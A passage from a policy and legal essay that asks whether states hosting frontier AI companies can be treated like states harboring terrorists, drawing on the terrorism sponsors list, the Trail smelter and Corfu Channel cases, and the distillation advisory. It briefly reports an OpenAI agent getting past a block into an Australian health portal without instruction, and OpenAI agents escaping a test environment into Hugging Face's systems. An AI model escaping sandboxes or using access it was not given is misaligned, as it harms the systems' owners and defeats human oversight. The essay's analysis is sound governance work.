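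The known damage was slight. At a press conference in New York, Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive information on matters such as spending (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the block to a low fence that the agent had climbed. He was worried because nobody had asked it to, according to a Vietnamese account, Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

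OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told Australia on September 10 by emailing a government agency's public inbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Australian officials did not fully understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22.

Albanese blamed OpenAI. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and said the company had taken "way too long" to report the intrusion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He also set up a taskforce to consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported, and why Australia's own security agencies had missed the intrusion.

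Australia is not known to have asked Washington for anything, though it may have done so privately, and the inquiry had barely started. In public, Albanese took the wider problem to the United Nations, where he argued for AI standards. A few days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for control of frontier models. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reports that he repeated his appeal for global standards after news that AI agents had also got into American government websites, which made the host country a victim too.

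Australia had little reason to press the United States as host. In the railway station example, state B writes to state A because it cannot reach the band in the hills. Albanese could call Altman, who answered, and OpenAI explained the weakness its agent had found. OpenAI also does business in Australia, which gives the Australian government leverage over it that the United States never had over al-Qaeda. Australia depends on American forces for much of its defense, so it would want to avoid a quarrel with Washington over health statistics.

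This could change if the inquiry led to charges. An Australian prosecutor might need records held in California, or want to extradite an employee, and American officials and courts would have to decide whether to help. A refusal would resemble the American judge's decision to protect an IRA member from extradition. It would give Australia a complaint against the United States itself, although a much smaller one than Bush had against the Taliban.

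### The four conditions

| Condition | Taliban Afghanistan, September 2001 | United States, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The guest is dangerous | It had carried out lethal attacks and promised more | Its agents have broken into computer systems; experts disagree about far worse harm |
| The host knows | It knew its guests and what they were for | It knows the companies and has heard of several intrusions |
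| The host could act | Probably, at a high price at home | Yes |
| The host refused a demand | Repeatedly, from 1998 | No government is known to have made one |

Al-Qaeda had bombed two embassies and a warship before September 2001, and bin Laden had publicly called for the killing of Americans. The worst known AI incidents are much milder. In the best-known one, from July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. A government that judged AI companies only by what their systems had done could justify fines and better controls, but hardly calling a host state an enemy.

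The stronger claim is about what the companies may build next, and it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose one government thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a company's model will cause a disaster killing ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than three times the toll of September 11. A second government, looking at the same company and the same incidents, could put the chance at 1 in a million, for an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. In 2001 governments disagreed about whether bin Laden was guilty, but they agreed that hijacked airliners were deadly.

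The host's knowledge is easier to establish. Frontier companies advertise their models, and Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke to the Security Council about the risks in September 2026. But a state can know that a company does risky work without knowing that its agent is about to enter a foreign computer. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for weeks, and there is no sign that Washington knew sooner. The Taliban similarly knew their guests but apparently not the September 11 plot. Critics of the Taliban could point to two earlier attacks on the United States, and critics of Washington can now point to several intrusions by OpenAI's agents, so a claim of surprise will be less convincing next time.

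The United States and China clearly meet the condition of ability. The US government temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and China has its own means of influencing its companies. But closing a company is easier than preventing its accidents. A camp full of fighters is dangerous whatever they are doing that day, while a regulator would have to find the dangerous training run or test among thousands of ordinary ones. A host that wanted to comply might not know how to do so without stopping all the work.

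The biggest gap in any charge of harboring against an AI host is that the host must have refused a demand, and nobody has made one in public. It would also be hard to draft a demand that a host could plainly obey or refuse. "Stop your companies from building dangerous AI" is as open-ended as "stop harboring terrorists." A narrower demand would be much easier to check. For example, Australia could ask the United States to require its AI companies to report any intrusion to the affected government within, say, three days of finding it, rather than the ten or more that OpenAI took.

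### How a company differs from a terrorist group

Training a powerful model is legal in the United States, but this is a limited defense because the host writes the law. American law also protected much of the political work and fundraising that helped the IRA, and Britain still complained. The defense is stronger when the accuser allows the same work at home. In August 2026 Albanese said that Australia wanted investment in frontier AI and in large data centers for training it, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). His government could object to how OpenAI ran its tests, but not to the United States hosting such companies.

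Terrorists also mean to do harm, whereas OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend. This is plausible, since the company gained nothing from the portal. Intent matters a great deal for any claim of self-defense, and a model straying into a statistics portal during a test is nowhere near an armed attack. But a host's duty to prevent harm does not depend on the private party's intent. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges never found out who had laid the mines, but they still held Albania responsible for keeping silent about them.

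Hosting an AI company is more like the Trail smelter case than like harboring terrorists. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The smelter was a lawful business and was not intended to harm its neighbors. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct. It ordered compensation and controls on the fumes, which is far milder than the harboring doctrine's threat that host states will share the terrorists' fate. The tribunal also limited its rule to serious injury proven by clear and convincing evidence. The Medicare intrusion was probably too minor to qualify, and a disaster that has not happened yet cannot meet that standard of proof.

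People who fear AI most would object to waiting for proof. The Trail tribunal could wait for evidence because crops grow back, but if a model could kill millions, proof would arrive too late, and a rule requiring it would forbid the only action that helps. Their opponents can answer that any government could accuse a rival of future harm, and the rival would have no way to clear itself. Bush's 2002 Strategy also argued for acting before threats had fully formed, and the usual reason for distrusting such arguments is the invasion of Iraq six months later, over weapons that turned out not to exist. Intrusions like those of 2026 are small-scale evidence that companies cannot always keep their agents within bounds, and a government can ask a host to act on that evidence without settling the argument about extinction.

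Al-Qaeda gave the Taliban money, so hosting an AI company differs from harboring terrorists not in the host's income but in the company's customers abroad. Many Australians use OpenAI's products, and if their government tried to close the company, it would be taking something from its own voters. Having customers abroad also exposes the company to foreign law. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that the Office of AI, which Australia created in July 2026, should tell AI companies that they must follow Australian rules if they want to operate there. She added that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models, which would make it awkward for Australia to accuse the United States of tolerating what Australia had not yet regulated either.

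In 2001 murder and hijacking were already crimes almost everywhere, and Resolution 1373 soon required states not to shelter the people who commit them. No treaty or resolution forbids training an AI model, though some people have proposed such a ban. Most countries do punish unauthorized access to computer systems, so Australia's inquiry could consider charges.

International law is less helpful on intrusions. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) sorts governments into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access by a state to another state's systems is unlawful. Most Western governments require some effect, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that there is a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided saying whether there is one. Copying some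 statistics might break the first rule but probably not the second. All three positions concern intrusions by states, so none would cover an OpenAI agent unless Australia could attribute the agent's acts to the United States.

The last difference is that the United States has independent courts and regulators. The Taliban's courts could not have given bin Laden an independent trial, whereas a foreign government or company can sue OpenAI before independent American judges. This should make threats unnecessary in most cases. But a host with better institutions has less excuse for not using them, and the United States benefits from this difference only if it has laws for its courts to apply.

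### What the two kinds of host share

Albania, Canada and the Taliban had almost nothing in common except that harm from their territory fell on outsiders. AI makes it easier for harm to cross borders. The OpenAI agent reached an Australian government system without anyone leaving their country, and its next target could be in any country with an internet connection. The people at risk have no vote in the host country, so its politicians have little reason to weigh their safety against jobs and tax revenue at home.

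In both cases, the host benefits from the group it hosts. The Taliban depended heavily on al-Qaeda's money and fighters. Washington does not depend on any single AI company to that extent, but it buys from several and sees the industry as a source of national power. According to Kurosaki, an American executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to treat AI systems as critical national infrastructure and prioritize defending them against cyberattack. Protecting models from theft makes everyone safer, but the order also shows that the American government considers these companies worth guarding. A foreign government asking it to restrain them would have to overcome that view.

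The most important similarity is that only the host can easily stop the work. Australia took its portal offline and moved the data to safer systems, but it could not enter an American data center and switch off a training run. An American official could get a court order, or require the firm that rents out the computers to cut off a customer. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI and international law, says a host could ask such firms to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. It would make the duty heavier where the harm is more severe or likely, the risk is better known, and there is more control over the computers. It also warns against relabeling such harm as a use of force merely to fill a gap in the law.

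These similarities support a duty to prevent harm, but not the harboring doctrine's more distinctive claim that a host is as guilty as those it harbors. Canada owed American farmers compensation and better controls because the smelter stood on its soil and only Canada could regulate it. This obligation did not depend on finding that Canada itself had poisoned the crops.

### Grades of complicity for AI hosts

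Even a duty to prevent harm requires some way to distinguish between hosts. Byman's scale for states that host armed groups runs from directing and arming the groups down to not knowing about them or being unable to stop them. A similar scale for AI hosts might look like this.

| Host's relation to the work | What the government does | What it knows | Nearest grade for armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
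| State-run project | Sets the aims, pays and gives the orders | Nearly everything | Direction and arming |
| Subsidized firm | Gives money, land, power or chips | Whatever it asks in return | Active help, if it means to support the dangerous work |
| Licensed firm | Reviews the work and permits it | What the firm reports and inspectors find | No close match |
| Known but unregulated firm | Nothing directly | What is public | Toleration, if the danger was clear |
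| Project hidden from the government | Nothing | Little or nothing | Ignorance |

A state-run project needs no harboring doctrine, because the acts of a government's own organs are legally acts of the state. If a ministry's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia could complain directly to that ministry's government. The same applies to a secret government-run project, though the state's role is harder to prove.

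Subsidies are harder to classify as sponsorship, since governments support AI companies for many ordinary reasons. A cheap electricity contract for a data center does not show that the government wanted the company to build anything dangerous, whereas weapons sent to Hezbollah have fewer innocent uses. The Nicaragua judgment is another reason for caution, because even heavy financing and equipping of the contras did not make the United States legally responsible for their crimes. A subsidy becomes more like sponsorship if the government continues it after learning of a specific danger.

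Licensing fits the harboring doctrine worst. A government that licenses a model has examined and approved it, so under the "knowingly harbor" standard it is guiltier than a government that never looked, even though it was more careful.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without licensing there is a 10 percent chance each year of a serious incident abroad, and that a foreign accuser could then prove the host's knowledge three times in ten. Licensing cuts the chance of an incident to 4 percent, but the licensing files let the accuser prove knowledge nine times in ten. If other states punish only proven knowledge, the host's yearly chance of punishment is 3 percent without licensing and 3.6 percent with it. The host then has a reason not to license, even though licensing would make everyone else safer. To avoid this, accusers would have to accept a good licensing system as a defense, as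 the jurists of the 1920s accepted all reasonable measures.

Neither main host fits neatly into one row. The United States buys from its companies, protects them and sometimes restricts them, but during 2026 it mostly let them decide what to train. China registers models, which resembles licensing, and directs procurement and computing power toward chosen firms. A foreign accuser could place China higher on the scale because of that control, and Beijing could reply that a responsible host is supposed to have it.

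### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The clearest accusation of toleration so far came from Washington and concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique within a company, but American companies forbid outsiders to use their models this way. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

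On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests since at least late 2024. It alleges that the companies used resellers and shared subscriptions to hide their activity, and that distillation had become the core of their development strategy.

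The agencies link the Chinese government to the companies' conduct in two short phrases. They say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and, a few pages later, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government." They give no source in either passage. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, so if the agencies used the word in that sense, they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* points out that the agencies did not say the companies had Beijing's blessing, though it says readers might infer it.

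On Byman's scale this is an accusation of toleration, which counts as passive sponsorship. The agencies did not allege that the host state gave orders, money or protection, and they made no demand. Their three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. The advisory therefore recommends denial but not punishment. A proposal on Just Security, a law and policy website, goes further and would have the United States use existing legal powers in escalating phases.

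The advisory's evidence about the companies is more detailed, but its dates seem inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They listed GPT-5 among those models, though OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3, or may have combined two periods. The discrepancy does not disprove the wider charge, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made independently, but a Chinese official could use it to challenge the advisory.

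Asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears," according to AP. She credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance and called for cooperation between the two countries. *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that she had not read the specific reports. In the remarks these outlets carried, she did not say whether the government knew what the six companies were doing or planned to look into it.

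American officials could not show that the Saudi government knew about the activities of the charity al Haramain until January 2003, when they gave Riyadh a detailed paper. A public advisory with six company names, model names and approximate dates gives Beijing similar notice. After September 8, Beijing can dispute the allegation but can hardly claim not to have heard of it. The agencies alleged that Chinese officials already knew in 2024 or 2025, and the advisory cannot show that.

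By China's own stated standard, tolerating the copying would be wrong. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that states should neither take part in nor "connive at" cyber activities that harm another country's security. Kurosaki quotes this while noting that many people consider China one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. If Chinese officials knew of the copying and let it go on, they could fairly be said to have connived at it, provided that copying an AI model counts as harming another country's security. The agencies argued that it does, warning that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*.

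That makes the harm real but indirect, and the conduct behind it may not be illegal. The advisory describes companies violating terms of use, which are contracts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law gave them a clear basis to sue. The specialist may have had a national interest in saying so, but the lack of a clear basis to sue would help explain why the companies went to the government. A host can hardly share the guilt for conduct that the accuser's own courts might not punish.

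The accusation could also be made against the United States if awareness is enough to implicate a government, because the American government now knows that OpenAI's agents have entered computers in Australia. Defenders of the United States can point out that OpenAI reported its own intrusion, though late, while the Chinese companies allegedly hid theirs. That is a good reason to judge the companies differently, but a weaker reason to judge the governments differently, since both are accused of knowing about a private company's conduct and neither is accused of ordering it.

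### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The advisory came out shortly before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI, which probably explains the timing, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. The talks produced no ultimatum, and on September 25 the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and regular talks it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

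A channel could supply some of what the case against AI hosts lacks. If Beijing used it to tell Washington that a named American company's agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network, and asked Washington to make the company stop, the United States would know about the intrusion and have a specific request to grant or refuse. If it did nothing, China would have a much stronger complaint than any government had in September 2026. Acting would remove the complaint, which is presumably what both governments want from the channel.

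It is unclear whether they would use it that way. The sender of such a notice has to admit that someone got into its systems, and perhaps reveal how it found out. American officials withheld intelligence from the Saudis for similar reasons. The receiver may also prefer not to be told, for the same reason that a host might avoid licensing. Much would also depend on what counts as an incident. A runaway agent obviously would count, but Washington might want to include distillation, and Beijing would probably refuse.

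Turkey and Syria also set up a direct telephone line in their 1998 Adana agreement. But Syria had promised not to allow the PKK weapons, money or camps, so Turkish officials could use the line to hold Syria to that promise. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have promised the other anything about what its companies may build. Their channel also connects only the two largest hosts. Australia, which hosts no leading AI company, learned about the June intrusion from an email to a public inbox.

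## The terrorism sponsors list as a model for listing AI host states

When the US secretary of state formally designates a foreign government a state sponsor of terrorism, fixed penalties take effect, and the government can get off the list only through a procedure set by law. By autumn 2026, three governments remained on the list: Cuba, Iran and North Korea. By contrast, nothing follows automatically if Washington or Beijing ignores a complaint made through their new channel. The list could be a model for holding states answerable for the AI companies on their soil, since the harboring doctrine had neither set penalties nor a set way out.

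### How the list works

The list rests on three statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021). They respectively cover foreign aid, arms, and exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under each, the secretary of state must find that a government has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism." None specifies how many times counts as "repeatedly," and none defines international terrorism. A separate law, on annual reports to Congress, defines it as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents, involving the citizens or territory of more than one country.

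For a while the standard came close to the harboring doctrine. In 2004, following the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, Congress amended the export law to count sanctuary as support. The definition covered any government that agrees to let terrorists train, raise money or recruit on its territory, or that knowingly "allows, tolerates, or disregards" this, which is nearly Byman's passive sponsorship. Congress repealed most of that export law in 2018, and the wording survives only in the law on annual reports. A secretary of state who wants to list a government for toleration now has to argue that toleration is a form of support.

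The penalties come from the three statutes and from other laws that refer to the list.

| Area | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|
| Arms | Americans, and foreign companies they control, may not supply weapons; willful violators face up to 20 years in prison |
| Aid | Most aid stops, including food aid and Export-Import Bank financing |
| Dual-use exports | More goods need an American license |
| Loans | The United States must oppose loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
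| Finance | Americans face limits on transactions with the listed government |
| Lawsuits | The government can lose its immunity in American courts |

The export penalty also applies to foreign companies. Suppose a French firm builds a server in which controlled American parts make up 15 percent of the value. It can sell the server to most countries without a US license, because the usual threshold is 25 percent. The threshold for listed countries is 10 percent (law firm Steptoe, *US rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism designation*, 2026), so selling the server to one of them would require a license.

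A foreign government can normally have a lawsuit dismissed because it is immune, but an exception lets victims of terrorism sue states on the list. Saudi Arabia has never been on the list, so relatives of people killed on September 11 could not use this exception against it. Congress passed another law in 2016 that let them sue.

The president can waive some of the penalties case by case. He can waive the penalties on aid for national security or humanitarian reasons, but the U.S. Code requires him to consult Congress.

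### Getting on and off

A government can leave the list in two ways. The president can certify to Congress that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it is not supporting terrorism, and that it has promised not to do so in future. Or he can certify, 45 days in advance, that it has given no support for six months and has made the same promise. On paper, the second route lets a sitting government qualify for removal after six months. Congress can block removal by this route with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress did not try to block the removal of Libya or Cuba.

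| Government | On the list | What came before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1979–1982, 1990–2004 | War with Iran, in which Washington leaned toward Iraq; then the American invasion |
| South Yemen | 1979–1990 | Merger with North Yemen |
| Syria | 1979–2026 | Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad |
| Libya | 1979–2006 | The Lockerbie settlement and the weapons deal |
| Cuba | 1982–2015, 2021 to now | President Obama's announcement that he would restore diplomatic relations |
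| Iran | 1984 to now | Never removed |
| North Korea | 1988–2008, 2017 to now | Nuclear talks |
| Sudan | 1993–2020 | A new government, and payments to victims |

The United States has removed countries from its list of state sponsors of terrorism eight times. In four cases, the government responsible for the listing was no longer in power. In the other four, the government was still in power, and Washington later relisted three of those countries. Libya is the only country that left the list under the same ruler and was never relisted. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, died in an uprising that American aircraft had supported.

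The Taliban, the original target of Bush's harboring doctrine, do not appear in the table because the United States never put them on the list. It apparently left them off because it did not recognize them as a government and did not want a listing to imply recognition.

Libya's removal from the list was tied to compensation for its victims. The 2003 settlement promised $10 million to each family of a Lockerbie victim, but $2 million of that depended on the United States taking Libya off the list. Libya had stopped backing attacks on Americans years before it came off in May 2006, so its conduct under the statute had barely changed. After the removal, the Senate resolved that Bush should not accept a Libyan envoy without assurances that Libya would keep settling its victims' claims.

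The Bush administration took North Korea off the list in October 2008 to rescue nuclear talks, which broke down anyway. The Middle East Forum's *Playing Politics with Terrorist Designations Defeats Their Purpose*, a hostile opinion piece, says there was evidence at the time that North Korea was helping Hezbollah. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson put North Korea back on the list in November 2017, after its operatives allegedly killed its ruler's half-brother with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport. Sanctions on North Korea were already so heavy that Tillerson said the practical effects might be limited.

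Sudan waited longest to be rewarded for cooperating. In 2015 the State Department still listed it while calling it a "generally cooperative counterterrorism partner," according to WGBH's *Who's on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and why* (2015). The army removed Sudan's dictator, Omar al-Bashir, in 2019, and the new government agreed to pay $335 million to victims of al-Qaeda's attacks on the two embassies and the *Cole*. In October 2020, days after President Trump announced that he would remove Sudan from the list, it also agreed to normalize relations with Israel, which no statute on terrorism requires.

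Cuba's status has followed American elections more closely than Cuban conduct. President Obama took it off the list in 2015. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo put it back in January 2021, eight days before Trump left office, citing the American fugitives Cuba sheltered and its refusal to extradite Colombian guerrilla leaders who had come to Havana for peace talks. President Biden moved to take Cuba off six days before his own term ended, and Trump reversed this on his first day back. In November 2026, Trump was adding sanctions to try to force political change in Havana (Amiri 2026, *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers*). Expelling every fugitive would probably not be enough to get Cuba off the list.

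Syria left the list of state sponsors of terrorism on August 24, 2026, after 46 years. Its new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had led Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. Washington took Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham off its terrorist lists the same day (Güngör, 2026, *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*). Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, credited Syria with joining the coalition against the Islamic State and disrupting several terrorist networks, and said the removal would clear the way for private investment. The case suggests that a change of government matters a great deal, even when the new rulers were recently on a terrorist list themselves.

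Critics with different politics have reached much the same view of the list. Clawson (2010), in *What is the Purpose of the U.S. Foreign Terrorist Organizations List?*, called it a list of governments "Washington simply does not like" and pointed out that Lebanon was missing although Hezbollah sat in its governing coalition. *America's useless terrorism list*, a 2008 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the list existed only to punish enemies, but conceded that the promise of removal worked as an incentive. A defender could build on that concession, since a listed government would have no reason to bargain if the United States could never lift the penalty. But a government that can get off the list by pleasing Washington on other matters, and can be put back on when the president changes, learns little about what it has to do to be left alone.

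### What listing does to a government's conduct

Libya had been on the list for nine years when its agents blew up the airliner over Lockerbie, and Iran had been on it for nearly twenty when it began arming the militias that killed American troops in Iraq. Listing did not stop either state, though both might have done more with better access to weapons and credit.

Researchers have mostly studied sanctions in general and have rarely separated the list from other penalties. Bapat and colleagues counted 25 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened sanctions on a state hosting transnational terrorists, and 15 in which one imposed them. Only four of the 15 brought a positive result, and all four also involved the threat or use of military force. By this count, economic penalties alone have rarely changed a host's behavior. The count may understate the effect of threats, because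 a host that intends to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions are imposed.

Their theory also predicts that sanctions tend to fall on moderately strong states, such as Syria. Very weak states tend to escape because they look too weak to be sponsors, and strong states escape because cutting trade with them costs too much. Other studies they cite found that threats work better when they come through international institutions, target democracies and put a lot of trade at risk. The American list rarely meets any of these conditions. As WGBH noted, other countries may go on trading with a listed government.

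Jo, Phillips and Alley (2025) studied the 80 groups on the separate American list of terrorist groups between 1997 and 2019. They found that sanctions were likely to reduce attacks by groups that could not easily change how they raised money, but found no evidence of fewer attacks by groups that could. Groups are not states, but the ability to adapt seems likely to matter for states too. A penalty on an AI host would matter most if it denied the host something it could not buy elsewhere.

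### Ransomware and wrongful detention

American politicians have tried to apply the same model to other harms. In May 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have created a list of state sponsors of ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The secretary of state would have listed any country whose government supported such schemes, including by giving the criminals safe haven, and the penalties would have matched those for sponsors of terrorism. Russia was the obvious candidate, because many of the gangs work there undisturbed as long as they leave Russian victims alone.

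This is the nearest precedent for an AI host list, because it concerned private, profit-seeking groups that use computers to do harm across borders while the host state does nothing to stop them. Congress appears to have left the provision out of the law it passed that December, and the State Department is not known to have named any sponsor of ransomware. The provision would also have had limited effect on Russia, which was already under some of the world's heaviest sanctions for invading Ukraine.

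The second attempt got further when Trump signed an executive order on September 5, 2025, that let the secretary of state name state sponsors of wrongful detention, meaning governments that jail Americans unjustly, often to trade them for something. The secretary can impose sanctions and visa bans on these countries, restrict aid and exports, and limit Americans' travel there. The State Department reportedly listed Iran in February 2026 and Afghanistan in March, which put the Taliban on an American list of state sponsors for the first time.

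A list works better for wrongful detention than for terrorism because the victim is known and the government holding them can end the offense quickly by releasing them. A bill in Congress on the same subject included a simple test of whether the government had failed to release the prisoner within 30 days of official notice. However, the new label does not replace the usual bargaining over prisoners, and a government that wants a prisoner exchange may be willing to stay on the list until it gets one.

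### Drafting a list of AI hosts

An AI version of the list would first need a trigger for listing a state. The arms statute for terrorism sponsors already covers some related conduct. Congress widened it in 1994 to cover governments that willfully help a group get a nuclear device, and in 2002 to cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to the U.S. Code's *Transactions with countries supporting acts of international terrorism*. A government could probably be listed today for giving terrorists an AI model so that they could make a biological weapon, but probably not for letting a company sell the same model to the public, because that would not be willful help.

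Listing an ordinary host state would have to depend on notice. A government might be listed if, twice within two years, it received written notice that an AI system run from its territory had broken into another country's computers, and both times failed to make the company report fully and fix the fault within 30 days. The Medicare intrusion would not count, since Australia is not known to have sent Washington any notice. A host that licensed its companies and enforced the license would not be listed, so governments would have no reason to avoid learning what their companies do.

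This trigger misses the case that worries people most, in which a company trains a dangerous model and no incident occurs until it is too late. Lawmakers could also set a higher bar. A 2024 American law, published by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), covers states that back Hamas and similar groups, but only if they "knowingly" provide "significant" support. Those words protect innocent hosts, but every accused government can dispute whether they apply to it.

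The secretary of state must publish each designation, but the arms statute does not require him to publish the evidence for it. Clawson illustrated the problems this can cause with the case of the People's Mujahedin of Iran, an opposition group that was on the American list of terrorist organizations. In 2007 a British commission with access to secret intelligence called Britain's listing of the group "perverse." European judges repeatedly overturned the European Union's listing. In an American appeals court in 2010, the government's lawyer acknowledged that the public record contained no evidence for keeping the group listed. The State Department removed the group from its list in 2012.

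A similar panel could judge AI cases, with access to secret material and the power to reject a listing. It would need records from both sides, because the victim has the logs of the break-in and the company has the record of its agent's instructions. A host could clear itself by handing over the company's records, and the panel could count a refusal against it, as the judges in the Corfu Channel case drew inferences when Albania controlled the evidence. But governments might rather lose a case than reveal how they traced an intruder.

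Most of the penalties that come with a terrorism listing would have little effect on a state that hosts AI labs. The United States and China do not depend on foreign aid or World Bank loans. Other penalties would have more effect, but only on some host states.

| Penalty | United States | China | Malaysia or the Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | Nobody is placed to do it | Slows its companies | Could stop new data centers |
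| Cut off cloud services | Its own companies sell most of them | Hurts companies that rent computers abroad | Could cost data centers their tenants |
| Close markets to AI products | Real, if many countries join | Some loss of foreign customers | Little, since few products are theirs |
| Allow lawsuits against the state | Embarrassing, hard to collect | The same | Assets abroad at risk |

Closing a market is the one penalty that a country without chips of its own could impose on the United States. In an invented example, complying with a demand would cost the host 10 a year. A country that buys 2 worth of AI services a year could not make the host comply by refusing to buy, but a group of countries that buys 12 could. The group's own citizens would lose services that might be worth 18 a year to them. If closing the market had a 60 percent chance of getting the host to act, it would be worth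 doing only if the harm avoided was above 30 a year. The theft of a few spending statistics would do far less harm than that, so the threat would be believable only for a much more serious harm.

Getting off the list should be easier than getting on it, or a host has no reason to change. A listed AI host could leave by passing a law that makes companies report intrusions within three days and letting outside inspectors verify compliance for a year. Pakistan similarly left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list by completing a published plan. It would also help if every listing lapsed after a year unless the panel renewed it, so that no country stayed on through habit, as Cuba arguably did. The drawback is that a host could wait out the year.

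Removal from the list must also bring relief quickly, and Syria's removal did so only in part. Steptoe warned exporters in August 2026 that Syria was still in the strictest group for dual-use exports and still faced a policy of denial for arms, because the responsible departments had not yet rewritten their rules. A government weighing an offer would notice the delay.

### The listing power as the largest host

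The United States is the obvious country to run such a list, because it controls the best chips and has decades of practice. The terrorism statutes apply only to foreign governments, so an American AI list modeled on them would exclude the United States itself, which has 72 percent of the world's AI compute. The main candidate would then be China, followed by states that rent computers to Chinese companies, which American export rules already reach. Beijing would see the list as a trade weapon presented as a safety measure, and so might governments that share Washington's fears about AI. Clawson warned that when other governments see a list of terrorist groups as political, they become less willing to help enforce it.

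A coalition could list the United States instead. The United States is a democracy with a great deal of AI trade at risk, and a large coalition could act through an international institution, all conditions under which Bapat and colleagues said threats work better. But the United States can retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A government that listed the United States might soon lack the chips to run its own AI models. China could make a list too, but Chinese companies would be on the other side's list, and the two would probably cancel each other out.

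The Financial Action Task Force tries to avoid this problem by having members, including the United States, examine one another. In 2016 its examiners gave the United States the lowest rating for failing to record who really owned companies registered there, a gap that helps criminals and terrorists hide money, but the country did not go on the grey list. Congress passed a law requiring companies to disclose their owners, which took effect in 2024, and the examiners raised the rating. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

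## Proposals to hold states answerable for unauthorized AI training

A government on the American terrorism list can object that the United States both wrote and interprets the rule it is accused of breaking. A treaty could weaken that objection, because its signatories would have accepted the rule. A treaty could also make a state responsible for a private company's conduct. Under the International Law Commission's general rule, a state is not responsible for private conduct as such, unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Several proposed AI agreements would have governments give such undertakings about unauthorized training, which means training a model beyond an agreed limit without permission. They differ over whether the company or its host state is liable for a breach, and over what signatories may do to countries that have not signed.

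### The 2025 draft agreement

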